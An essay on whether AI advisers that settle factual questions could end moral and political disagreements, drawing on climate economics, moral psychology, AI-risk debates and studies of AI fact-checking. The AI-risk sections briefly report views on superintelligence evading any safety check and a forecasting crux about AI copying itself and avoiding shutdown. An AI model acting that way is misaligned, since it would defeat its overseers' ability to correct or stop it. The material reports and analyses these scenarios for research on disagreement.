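Governments use the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, to decide how strict climate rules should be. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, using a discount rate of 2%. The figure was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled the estimate, and both rates are well inside the range that most of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues would accept. The agency used three separate sets of damage estimates, which gave nearly the same figure at 2%.

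Newer work has made the damage estimates look much less settled. In a working paper first released in 2024, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated damage from changes in the temperature of the whole planet, where most earlier studies had used changes within each country. Their social cost of carbon was more than $1,000 a tonne, with a discount rate similar to the agency's. In 2026 Bernardo Bastien-Olvera and colleagues found that adding harm to the oceans, including coral reefs, fisheries and ports, nearly doubled the cost in their model. A late-2024 study of more than 1,800 published estimates, by Frances Moore and colleagues, found that besides discounting, the results depended heavily on whether the damage lasted, how the model represented the climate, and whether a loss counted for more when it fell on poor people.

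Mistakes in the data can matter as much as the discount rate. A much-cited study in *Nature* had projected that severe warming would cut world income by about 62% by 2100. In 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the result depended on faulty data from Uzbekistan, and that the projected loss fell to about 23% without that country. The original researchers retracted the study that December.

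The factual part of the dispute is therefore larger now than it seemed in 2007, and capable advisers could do a lot to reduce it. They could quickly find errors like the one in the Uzbek data, and they might eventually explain why Bilal and Känzig's method produces such a high estimate. But some of the remaining differences are about values. A researcher who puts a price on a reef that few people will ever visit has to decide how much its existence matters, and one who counts a poor person's loss more heavily than a rich person's is making the same kind of judgement as someone choosing η.

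### Friedman's claim about economic policy

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman wrote that disagreements about economic policy among disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, came mainly from different predictions about what policies would do. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove these disagreements. The rest came from differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight". On the minimum wage, for example, he thought supporters and opponents both wanted everyone to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would help or would put poor people out of work.

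The economists Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba studied a similar question in a survey published in 1998. They asked 65 specialists in labour economics and 69 in public economics, all at leading American research universities, for their opinions of various policies and their best estimates of the relevant quantities, such as how much a higher minimum wage would reduce teenage employment. They also asked about respondents' political party and values, including their views on redistribution, the balance between efficiency and equality, and how far people should be responsible for themselves.

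The economists disagreed considerably about the policies, and their positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates or their party. This is evidence against Friedman's claim, at least for economists. They also disagreed widely about the estimates, and were more confident in them than such disagreement could justify. But settling the estimates would probably have changed fewer minds about the policies than Friedman expected.

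The minimum wage shows how this can happen. The median labour economist in the survey thought that raising it by 10% would reduce teenage employment by about 1%. If 1,000 teenagers earn the minimum and that estimate is right, about 10 lose their jobs and the other 990 get a 10% raise. One economist may think this a good trade, while another thinks it wrong to put 10 young people out of work for the benefit of the rest. Both may well keep their positions even if 20 teenagers would lose their jobs.

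The survey probably understates the importance of facts somewhat. A single number on a questionnaire is a rough measure of what an economist believes about a policy, and rough measures show weaker relationships than exact ones. Some of the questions about values were also close to questions about policy. An economist who says the government should redistribute more income has nearly said that she supports a particular redistributive programme, and both answers may reflect her beliefs about how well such programmes work. Friedman was also writing about citizens, who may have more mistaken predictions to correct than people who have spent their careers studying a policy's effects.

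## Political disputes over harm: shared values or different ones

Climate economists put their values into a formula, so an outsider can see where two of them differ. Americans who argue about abortion, immigration or policing have no such formula, so psychologists have to infer from surveys what they disagree about. According to one research programme, liberals and conservatives share a concern with harm but disagree about who is at risk of it. Another has reached a nearly opposite answer, that they give different weight to several moral concerns, of which harm is only one. Agreement among AI advisers might end a good deal of political conflict if the first programme is right, but much of it would survive if the second is.

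### Supposing that the facts are different

The first view owes much to the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) recounts his argument that people judge actions by the harm they do, and disagree because they make different assumptions about what is harmful and who can be harmed. Cecilia Wainryb, who worked with Turiel, tested part of this idea in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991). She used the term "informational assumptions" for beliefs about how the world works that bear on a moral question.

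One of Wainryb's cases concerned a father who spanks his son for misbehaving. People who approved tended to believe that spanking teaches children to behave, and those who disapproved tended to believe that it does not. When Wainryb asked them to suppose the opposite and judge the father again, their verdicts tended to change accordingly. Because each person judged the same act twice, differences in values between people could not have caused the change.

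Wainryb's method shares the weakness of Gallup's death penalty questions, which also asked people to imagine facts they might not believe. Spanking is also a relatively easy dispute to settle with facts, because parents on both sides usually want a well-behaved child who comes to no lasting harm. But a parent who thinks hitting a child is wrong however well it works would not change her mind. The study is good evidence that some moral disagreements are factual, but it can't show how many are.

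### Four kinds of victim

Kurt Gray, who doubted that opponents of genetically modified food really ignore consequences, proposes in his theory of dyadic morality that people judge an act immoral when they see someone intentionally harming someone else. On this view, people must see a victim to condemn an act, and Gray and Kubin argue in *Victimhood* that liberals and conservatives often identify different ones.

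Jake Womick, Emily Kubin, Gray and colleagues tested this in a series of studies published in 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*. They asked Americans how vulnerable they considered four kinds of target: the environment, marginalised people such as immigrants, powerful people such as police officers, and the divine. In one study, 932 participants rated three targets of each kind and judged real-world scenarios in which those targets were the victims. Liberals rated the environment and marginalised people as more vulnerable than conservatives did, and the powerful and the divine as less vulnerable. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans.

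The two sides mostly ranked the groups' vulnerability in the same order. Even people on the extreme right thought transgender people and immigrants were more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. But they saw smaller differences between the groups than people on the extreme left, who saw chief executives as almost invulnerable. A University at Buffalo summary (2026) says conservatives view all the groups as equally vulnerable, a simpler account than Womick's own.

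The ratings seem to measure something real. They were highly stable when 920 people answered twice, a week apart. The political differences also appeared when 403 people saw only abstract definitions of the four kinds, so they were not just reactions to words like "immigrants". In another study, 186 people chose between pairs of real charities, knowing that the researchers would donate according to their choices, and tended to choose the charity for the group they had rated as more vulnerable.

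The vulnerability ratings also predicted moral judgements well. In one study, 400 people judged six scenarios, such as students burning an American flag, and the ratings predicted their judgements better than political orientation alone. In another, 484 people gave their positions on eight contested issues and completed a questionnaire from the rival theory. On issues involving the environment and marginalised people, the vulnerability ratings predicted people's positions much better than the questionnaire did.

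Vulnerability ratings could predict moral judgements better than ideology does and still leave most of the gap between left and right unexplained, because they also pick up differences among liberals and among conservatives. Suppose liberals rate the detention of illegal immigrants 4 out of 5 for immorality on average, and conservatives rate it 2. If liberals and conservatives who thought immigrants equally vulnerable still differed by 1 point, vulnerability ratings would account for half of the gap. Dolan gives no such figure for the real data.

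### Five concerns instead of one

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham's moral foundations theory holds that evolution gave people several separate kinds of moral intuition, concerned with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory's main finding, from a questionnaire about how much each concern matters to people's moral judgements, is that liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that when participants on both sides answered as a typical liberal or conservative, they got the direction of each difference right but exaggerated its size.

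The theory that political opponents hold different values is most convincing when two people agree about the effects of an act. If a man burns a flag alone in his garden, both may accept that nobody gets hurt, and one may still think he betrayed his country. Settling more facts would not resolve their disagreement.

*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) gives the theory some support. In the study, 568 Americans answered questions drawn from a set of 98, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. They ticked the arguments behind their own answer, then those they expected from someone who had given the opposite answer. Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which arguments belonged with which opinion. They seem to understand one another's reasons and still disagree, as one would expect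 if they weighed the same reasons differently. But a liberal who ticks "someone is physically harmed" as an opponent's reason need not believe that anyone is harmed, so the two sides may also disagree about the facts.

Researchers can also test whether people weigh consequences and moral rules differently by telling everyone what the consequences will be. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review research using dilemmas that each come in four versions. In one dilemma, a hospital director must decide whether to give an infected student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in another. In the other two versions, the moral rule requires an action, such as sending the student home for life-saving treatment, instead of forbidding one. Researchers can then estimate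 separately how much a person's answers depend on the consequences and on the rule.

Liberals were more sensitive than conservatives to consequences, but the two groups did not differ in sensitivity to the rules. The rules in these dilemmas concern harm and care, so the similar sensitivity to them fits Gray's view that people share those concerns. The difference over consequences fits it less well, because everyone had read the same consequences. Some participants may not have believed them, though, a problem that also arose with the trolley dilemmas.

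The questionnaire doesn't specify whose authority or whose group is at stake. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports two experiments that named a target group. Conservatives gave more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity even when the questions were about political moderates, which is evidence of a real difference in values. But when the questions were about conservatives, conservatives cared more than liberals about harm. Some of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives over harm may therefore come from people taking their own group's side. Facts about how badly a policy hurts the other group would do little to remove that bias.

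The weights may also result from people's politics. Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, cite research by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, who used data on the same people over time and found that political ideology predicted later moral intuitions much better than moral intuitions predicted later ideology. This fits poorly with a theory that traces political differences to innate intuitions, but it is less trouble for the claim that values divide people, since a person who acquired her loyalty from her party may hold it just as firmly.

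Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues' own survey suggests that the weights leave a good deal unexplained. Among 225 New York University students, conservatism had a correlation of 0.37 with the combined weight on loyalty, authority and purity, so the two share about 14% of their variation. The national figure may be higher, because students at one university probably differ less in their politics than the whole country does.

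Some of the weights may rest on facts. Other researchers they cite found that people who see the world as dangerous give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Crime statistics can partly show how dangerous the world is. An adviser that corrected someone's exaggerated fear of crime might lower the weight they give to authority, if the fear had raised it.

### What the purity items measure

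Purity is the hardest of the five concerns to describe in terms of harm, so the two programmes have argued about it most. In Haidt's best-known experiment, participants judged whether it is wrong for a brother and sister to have consensual, loving and safe sex. When participants said that the couple might have disabled children, the experimenter replied that the couple had used contraception, and he dismissed other appeals to harm in the same way. Eventually participants ran out of reasons, and Haidt concluded that reasons had probably not produced their judgement.

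Asking people to judge a case of sex between siblings in which nobody is harmed comes close to testing moral judgment with the facts held fixed. If participants accepted that nobody was harmed, their condemnation cannot have come from a belief about harm. Gray and colleagues doubt that they accepted it. A person may be unable to answer the experimenter and still suspect that sex between siblings will end badly for somebody.

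Their broader objection is that "purity" has no single meaning. They reviewed how psychologists had used the term between 1990 and 2019 and found about nine meanings, from respect for God to not eating gross things. Researchers have counted selling one's soul, keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing unmatched clothes as purity violations. The critics argue that such acts are alike only in not obviously hurting another person. Many are also strange, so people who condemn them may be reacting to the strangeness.

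The questionnaire's items have the same problem. Vartanova and colleagues list three purity arguments adapted from it: that someone violates standards of purity and decency, that someone does something disgusting, and that someone acts in a way God would approve of. A devout person may care greatly about God's approval but hardly at all about whether an act is disgusting. If conservatives score higher partly because more of them are religious, then part of the purity gap is a gap in religious belief.

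The gap would still be hard to close, because no adviser could settle to everyone's satisfaction whether God disapproves of an act. Gray and colleagues give the example of people who oppose gay marriage because they say it violates God's will, destroys the fabric of society or hurts children. Researchers can study how children fare, but an opponent who accepted good evidence that they do well would still have the other two arguments, which might matter more to her.

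### Could an adviser settle who is vulnerable?

In everyday use, "vulnerable" means easily harmed. An adviser could estimate the risk of harm if people agreed on what counts as harm and whose harm matters. They often don't, and a rating of vulnerability can combine that risk with a judgement of moral standing, meaning how much something matters for its own sake.

The fetus is the clearest example. Dolan reports that conservatives see fetuses as especially vulnerable. An adviser could tell both sides how many pregnancies end in miscarriage, how early a fetus can survive outside the womb, and how its nervous system develops. Whether it is conscious at a given stage is harder to establish. But a person who gives a fetus a low vulnerability rating presumably means that ending its life wrongs no one, or wrongs someone much less than killing a child would, since she cannot mean that it is hard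 to kill. Her rating is mostly about the fetus's moral standing, which those facts do not settle.

Everyone agrees that police officers have full moral standing, and there are good statistics on the dangers they face. American police officers die at work more often than the average worker and less often than loggers. An adviser could add figures on assaults, injuries and stress, which might correct someone who thinks that officers face death every day or almost never. People may still give different ratings because a conservative may be comparing an officer with an office worker, while a liberal may be comparing him with the unarmed man he has stopped. They may also disagree about what matters, such as whether a danger that an officer chose and is paid for should count as much as one that nobody chose, or whether public contempt for the police is a harm at all.

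An adviser could do more in disputes about the environment. How fast a forest is shrinking, whether a fish population can recover, and how much warming a reef can survive are factual questions, although some of the answers are uncertain forecasts. Some conservatives probably rate the environment as less vulnerable because they expect less damage, and better forecasts could change those ratings. Judging a forest's moral standing starts with asking whether damage to it is bad in itself or only because people and animals depend on it. Two people who agree that a forest will be gone in 50 years, and that nobody will miss it, may still disagree about whether cutting it down would be wrong.

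Calling a flag or God vulnerable stretches the word further. In the researchers' early work, people who rated the American flag as highly vulnerable also gave it higher moral status. "Vulnerable" must mean more here than easy to damage, since a newspaper is too. If it can describe a flag in that sense, then saying that conservatives see the flag as a victim comes close to saying that they value loyalty to the country. Gray's theory and Haidt's would then differ on how the mind works but have much the same implications for what an adviser could change.

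### Predicting verdicts and changing them

The invented example below shows that a vulnerability rating can predict verdicts perfectly even though correcting the rating changes none of them. Four people are asked whether it is wrong to scream abuse at a police officer. Each has a belief about how much danger officers face and a view of how much an officer's suffering matters, both scored from 0 to 5. Their vulnerability rating is the average of the two scores, but their verdict depends only on how much they think the suffering matters, and anyone who scores 3 or more on that condemns the abuse. An adviser then persuades all four that the danger is 3.

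| Person | Danger, as first believed | How much it matters | Rating before | Rating after | Condemns the abuse, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Henry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Irene | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Jack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | No |

Before the correction, people who condemn the abuse rate officers 2.5 points higher on average than people who do not. Afterwards the difference is 1.5 points. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would think that the adviser had closed two-fifths of the gap, even though nobody had changed sides.

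Real ratings could mislead in other ways. A person's verdict may shape her beliefs about who is at risk, as can happen with capital punishment. Party loyalty could also produce both the rating and the verdict. And the researchers asked about vulnerability to "mistreatment" as well as harm, so calling chief executives vulnerable to mistreatment is partly a moral judgement about how people treat them.

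In an experiment testing cause and effect, Womick and colleagues gave 506 people a story about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. Some participants wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable, some about how the homeless person might be, and the rest only read the story. Those who wrote about the executive's vulnerability judged his refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless person's judged it more harshly.

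This is better evidence than any correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned whom each participant would think about. But the writing task directed people's attention without correcting a mistake or settling a dispute about the story, and one could use it to push the same person in either direction. An adviser that did this would influence its principal's moral judgement by choosing whose suffering to dwell on, even if everything it said was true. The experiment also measured how wrong the refusal seemed, and a person can think an act somewhat less wrong without changing her mind about what the law should be.

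Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, is more hopeful in the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026). She suggests that efforts to reduce political conflict may work better if they address perceptions of vulnerability than if they try to change people's values, which she thinks are not very different. The shared ranking of groups gives the two sides something to start from, but it will often not be enough to settle a policy, because policies that protect one group usually disadvantage another. Two people may agree that a suspect is more vulnerable than the officer arresting him but disagree about a rule that would make arrests safer for suspects and slightly more dangerous for officers. An adviser could estimate the size of both effects, but the two people would still have to decide how many injured officers they would accept to spare a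 given number of suspects.

In a more informative study, researchers would ask people to estimate the danger in checkable units, such as deaths per 100,000 officers a year, and ask separately how much those deaths should count against other harms. They could then correct the estimates of a randomly chosen half and see whether that half's verdicts changed.

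## Debates about AI risk: which premises the two sides dispute

Researchers can also look for disputed facts and values in existing public arguments. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to do this with the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series whose guests include many people who build or study AI. The September 2026 revision covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

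Researchers compared optimists and pessimists in three debates: whether AI could wipe out humanity, what it will do to jobs, and whether AI companions are good for human relationships. They concluded that the first two debates are mostly about what AI will do and why, and much less about which outcomes are desirable. If so, AI advisers that agreed on every forecast could in principle end most of the disagreement in those two debates.

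### From an interview to a list of premises

The models first summarised what each guest said about AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. They then broke the argument for each conclusion into five types of premise, shown here with examples from the guests:

- Current fact: nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely.
- Forecast: AI will make many jobs go away.
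- Causal claim: automation produces wealth gaps.
- Definition: true connection means being deeply seen and understood.
- Value: real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI.

Guests left some premises unstated. The researchers assume that guests are trying to be coherent, so the models add any premises an argument needs to reach its conclusion. For example, one guest called the effects of automation an emergency, and the models added the premise that a change can call for emergency action if it harms many people, even if it benefits the average person.

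Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, did each step separately. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

The researchers then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic, unless both came from the same person. The models dropped a pair if one person could consistently hold both conclusions. This left 7,526 of 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 869 of 2,358 on jobs, and 265 of 1,030 on companionship. In each remaining pair, the models looked for "divergences", points where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing.

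A divergence is a "root" if it does not depend on another one. The models tested this by checking whether it would disappear if the speakers settled the other. Suppose two people disagree about whether a road will be busy because they disagree about whether a factory will open beside it. Settling the question about the factory would also settle the one about traffic, so the disagreement about the factory is the root. A pair can have several roots.

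Two doctoral students checked the first stage by extracting arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries and comparing them with the models' extractions. In November 2025 at least one student had reservations about 11 of the models' 109 arguments. After the researchers revised the method, the students checked the same 30 summaries again in June 2026. They accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented.

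The later stages, in which the models identify which premises conflict and which conflicts are roots, had no comparable check. In an earlier study with older models, Koçak and Puranam found that language models diagnosed the sources of conflicts in short stories nearly as well as people did, but too often attributed the conflicts to different beliefs about causes. The same bias here would inflate the share of causal disputes.

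### How often values were at the root

For each type of premise, the table gives the average share of a pair's roots that are of that type. The figure in brackets is the type's share of all the premises in the two arguments, which is the share of roots it would make up if divergences arose at random.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
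| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Guests cite many current facts but rarely dispute them, and disagree far more often about forecasts and causes. Disputes of all three kinds count as factual disagreement in the broad sense, and together they make up about 85% of the roots of disagreement on existential risk, 93% on jobs and 60% on companionship.

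Values make up 33.4% of all divergences on companionship and 29.6% of the roots. Neither figure is reliably above the baseline of 25.6%, because the debate is small, with only 36 optimistic conclusions and 29 pessimistic ones. For roots, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points below the baseline to 17 points above it. Values make up a much larger share here than in the other two debates, but guests also talked about values more when they discussed companionship.

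### Three pairs of speakers

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about the existential risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. LeCun thinks people overstate the danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, much as they made turbojets safer over decades. If some systems go rogue, he thinks good ones can be used against them. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence forever. He compares it to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, and he thinks a system that modifies itself could evade any check.

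The models found seven disagreements between the two sides, three of them basic. The first is a forecast about whether AI will develop gradually enough for safeguards to keep up. The second is causal, about whether good AI systems could make a failure recoverable. The third, which the models labelled a current fact, is whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technologies is evidence about a risk that allows no second chance. The models classed the other four as consequences of the first, including whether engineers can reliably build obedience into AI. That is doubtful for the obedience question, because Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still hold that no test can guarantee how a self-modifying system will behave.

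According to the researchers, this is not a clash of values, because both men treat extinction as unacceptable. But Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee of permanent safety, while LeCun asks for risks that people can manage. People use turbojets without such a guarantee. How much safety is enough is partly a question of values, as the burden of proof for apple juice was, and the seven divergences do not include it.

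Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio, who gave his interview more than three years earlier, disagree about AI and jobs. Altman expects AI to eliminate many jobs, improve others and create new ones, leaving society richer. Dalio accepts that automation is beneficial on average but wants governments to treat its side effects as an emergency. They disagree on two causal questions, whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the job market will recover without deliberate policy. They also disagree on two questions of value, whether the change is desirable and whether a change that helps people on average but harms many calls for urgent action.

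The researchers say that few pairs disagree as much about values as about causes. Even between Altman and Dalio, the models may have overcounted disagreements about values. Altman praises a future in which people move to better jobs, and Dalio condemns one in which many people are left behind. If advisers convinced Dalio that nearly everyone who lost a job would soon find a better one, he might stop calling it an emergency without changing his values.

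Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, says that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better right away, and that AI companionship could reduce loneliness on a scale nothing else can match. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worries about AI personas on dating platforms because he prefers real human interaction. Their two basic disagreements are about values. They disagree on whether talking to an AI can be worth as much as talking to a person, and on whether the benefits justify using it as a substitute. Huberman does not dispute Kuyda's measurements, so better ones would not change his mind.

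These two may not disagree at all, though. Kuyda could think that a chatbot greatly helps someone with nobody to talk to and also that a friend would be better. One person could then hold both conclusions, so by their own test the researchers should have removed the pair.

### What the counts leave out

One objection is that people often leave their values unstated, so a method that works from transcripts may mistake silence for agreement. Truong and colleagues reply that their method also recovers unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises it found.

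This is a good reply for values that an argument needs, but the method cannot recover values that an argument can do without. "AI catastrophe is unlikely" and "nobody can control superintelligence" are both factual claims, so arguing for either takes few values. Values matter more once people ask what to do, such as how much risk of extinction to accept in return for new medicines, or how much weight to give the interests of people not yet born. Dalio's conclusion was about what to do and Huberman's was about what is preferable, and both pairs have value disputes at the root. But a conclusion about policy does not always involve a root dispute about values. The economist Paul Krugman argued that a universal basic income is not currently warranted, and his only root disputes with the investor Kai-Fu Lee were over a forecast and a current fact.

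Podcast guests are also a selected group, mostly researchers, founders and public figures. An illustrator who has lost work to AI might care less about forecasts than about whether anyone had the right to train a model on her drawings. The researchers sorted guests' conclusions into 107 topics but analysed only three, leaving out topics such as mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and creative rights, where values may well count for more.

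The shares of roots also do not measure how much disagreement would end if advisers settled the facts. A pair on existential risk has about 1.7 roots on average, and settling one may leave the others in place. If every value root were the only root in its pair, the 11.1% average would mean that values divide about 11% of pairs, and settling the facts could end the disagreement in the rest. If every value root were instead one of three in its pair, values would divide about a third of pairs, and settling the facts would end the disagreement in at most two-thirds. The published averages are compatible with either case.

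No one asked LeCun or Yampolskiy whether he would change his mind if he lost one of these arguments, so the models' answers are inferences.

### Two months of argument between forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, failed to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction. Some critics blamed a lack of serious engagement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's follow-up, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

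The project ran through April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

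The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
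|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because regulators and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a change that came from outside the project. Beliefs commonly shift only a little in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

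Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. Misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main one, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems would find one able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The median sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

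A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already comes to 0.1%. The expected effect of any evidence on the forecast is therefore small, even if the evidence would change it a lot once it arrived.

Long-term expectations mattered more. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, so much of the dispute is about timing.

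The last explanation was that the groups have different worldviews. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. This dispute about which evidence to trust is hard to classify as factual or moral. The few disputes of this sort that the podcast models could not label went into the values category.

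This collaboration is weak evidence that disputes about AI risk are not moral conflicts, though Truong and colleagues cite it as independent evidence for that claim. The central question was about a probability, and two people can argue about a probability for months without finding out how much risk each would accept. Some remarks suggest that the sceptics would have accepted very little. One called a 1% risk high, and another said that the policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

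### Settling a forecast before the event

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is a factual question, but nobody can check the answer yet, so advisers would settle it only if "every fact" includes forecasts. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. An adviser would need good estimates of all four.

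How hard it would be to kill everyone depends partly on things scientists can study now, such as how disease spreads and how isolated communities survive. The goals of future AI systems are harder to estimate, because the results of experiments on present systems may not apply to much more capable ones. Society's response depends on decisions people have not made yet, some of which will depend on what the advisers say. If advisers warned of a 20% risk and governments then imposed strict controls, the controls might reduce the risk below 20%.

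An adviser can avoid that last problem by giving conditional forecasts. Suppose all advisers agreed that the risk is 20% without strict controls and 2% with them. If people also agreed on what the controls' drawbacks would be, any remaining disagreement about the controls would be about values.

The advisers would also have to earn people's trust without a track record on questions like the risk of extinction by 2100. Most evidence about forecasting skill concerns events up to two years away. On some questions, experts have done better than simple extrapolation over 25 years, but their forecasts were much less accurate than over two years. A good short-term record would not show who is right about 2100, because experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about the near future and still disagreed about extinction. Both groups could also be wrong when their near-term forecasts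 differed. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

Advisers might agree only on a range of probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side has a star, and three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and reasoning cannot narrow that range until someone looks at those three sides. People who accept the range may still disagree about how much risk to take.

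People may also change their forecasts because others they trust have changed theirs. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried by 2030, and at 0.02% if they did not. The median concerned participant expected to lower their estimate to 6% if highly respected alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, changed their minds, and to raise it to 32% if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind among respected peers as a sign of surprising new information. Unanimous AI advisers might have the same effect, but their agreement would be good evidence only if they had reached it independently. Advisers that learned from much the same data could all make the same mistake.

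## Conversations with AI: whether corrected beliefs change moral positions

For AI advisers to end a moral dispute by settling the facts, they must give both sides the same answer, both sides must believe it, and the new belief must change what people think is right. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. There is good evidence that talking with a chatbot can change what people believe, but it is less clear whether different chatbots would give the same answers, or whether people with corrected beliefs would change their moral positions.

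### How often AI systems agree

On the social network X, users can reply to a post and ask a chatbot whether the post is true. In 2025, two chatbots answered these requests: Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, from an AI search company. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed about 1.67 million English-language requests from February to September 2025 in *@Grok Is This True?*. They also had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts.

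| Who is compared | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other, one rating a post true and the other false, on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. They differed less sharply on the remaining third. The human fact-checkers did not agree much more often. Competent people will label a post differently when it is partly true, or true but misleading, as the pathologists did with the doubtful slides of rat livers.

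In both the 2025 and 2026 data, the AI systems contradicted each other on roughly one post in five when each gave a definite verdict. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected requests that users sent to Grok in January and February 2026, and had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. Where the model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Agreement looks higher than in 2025, but these figures leave out posts on which either system was undecided. Leaving out the milder differences from the 2025 data in a similar way brings agreement there to about 79% (52.6 out of 66.2).

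That is a lot for systems that are supposed to settle disputes, although people tend to ask about posts they already doubt, which are probably harder to judge than most. A user who got two contradictory verdicts would often have little basis for choosing between them, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

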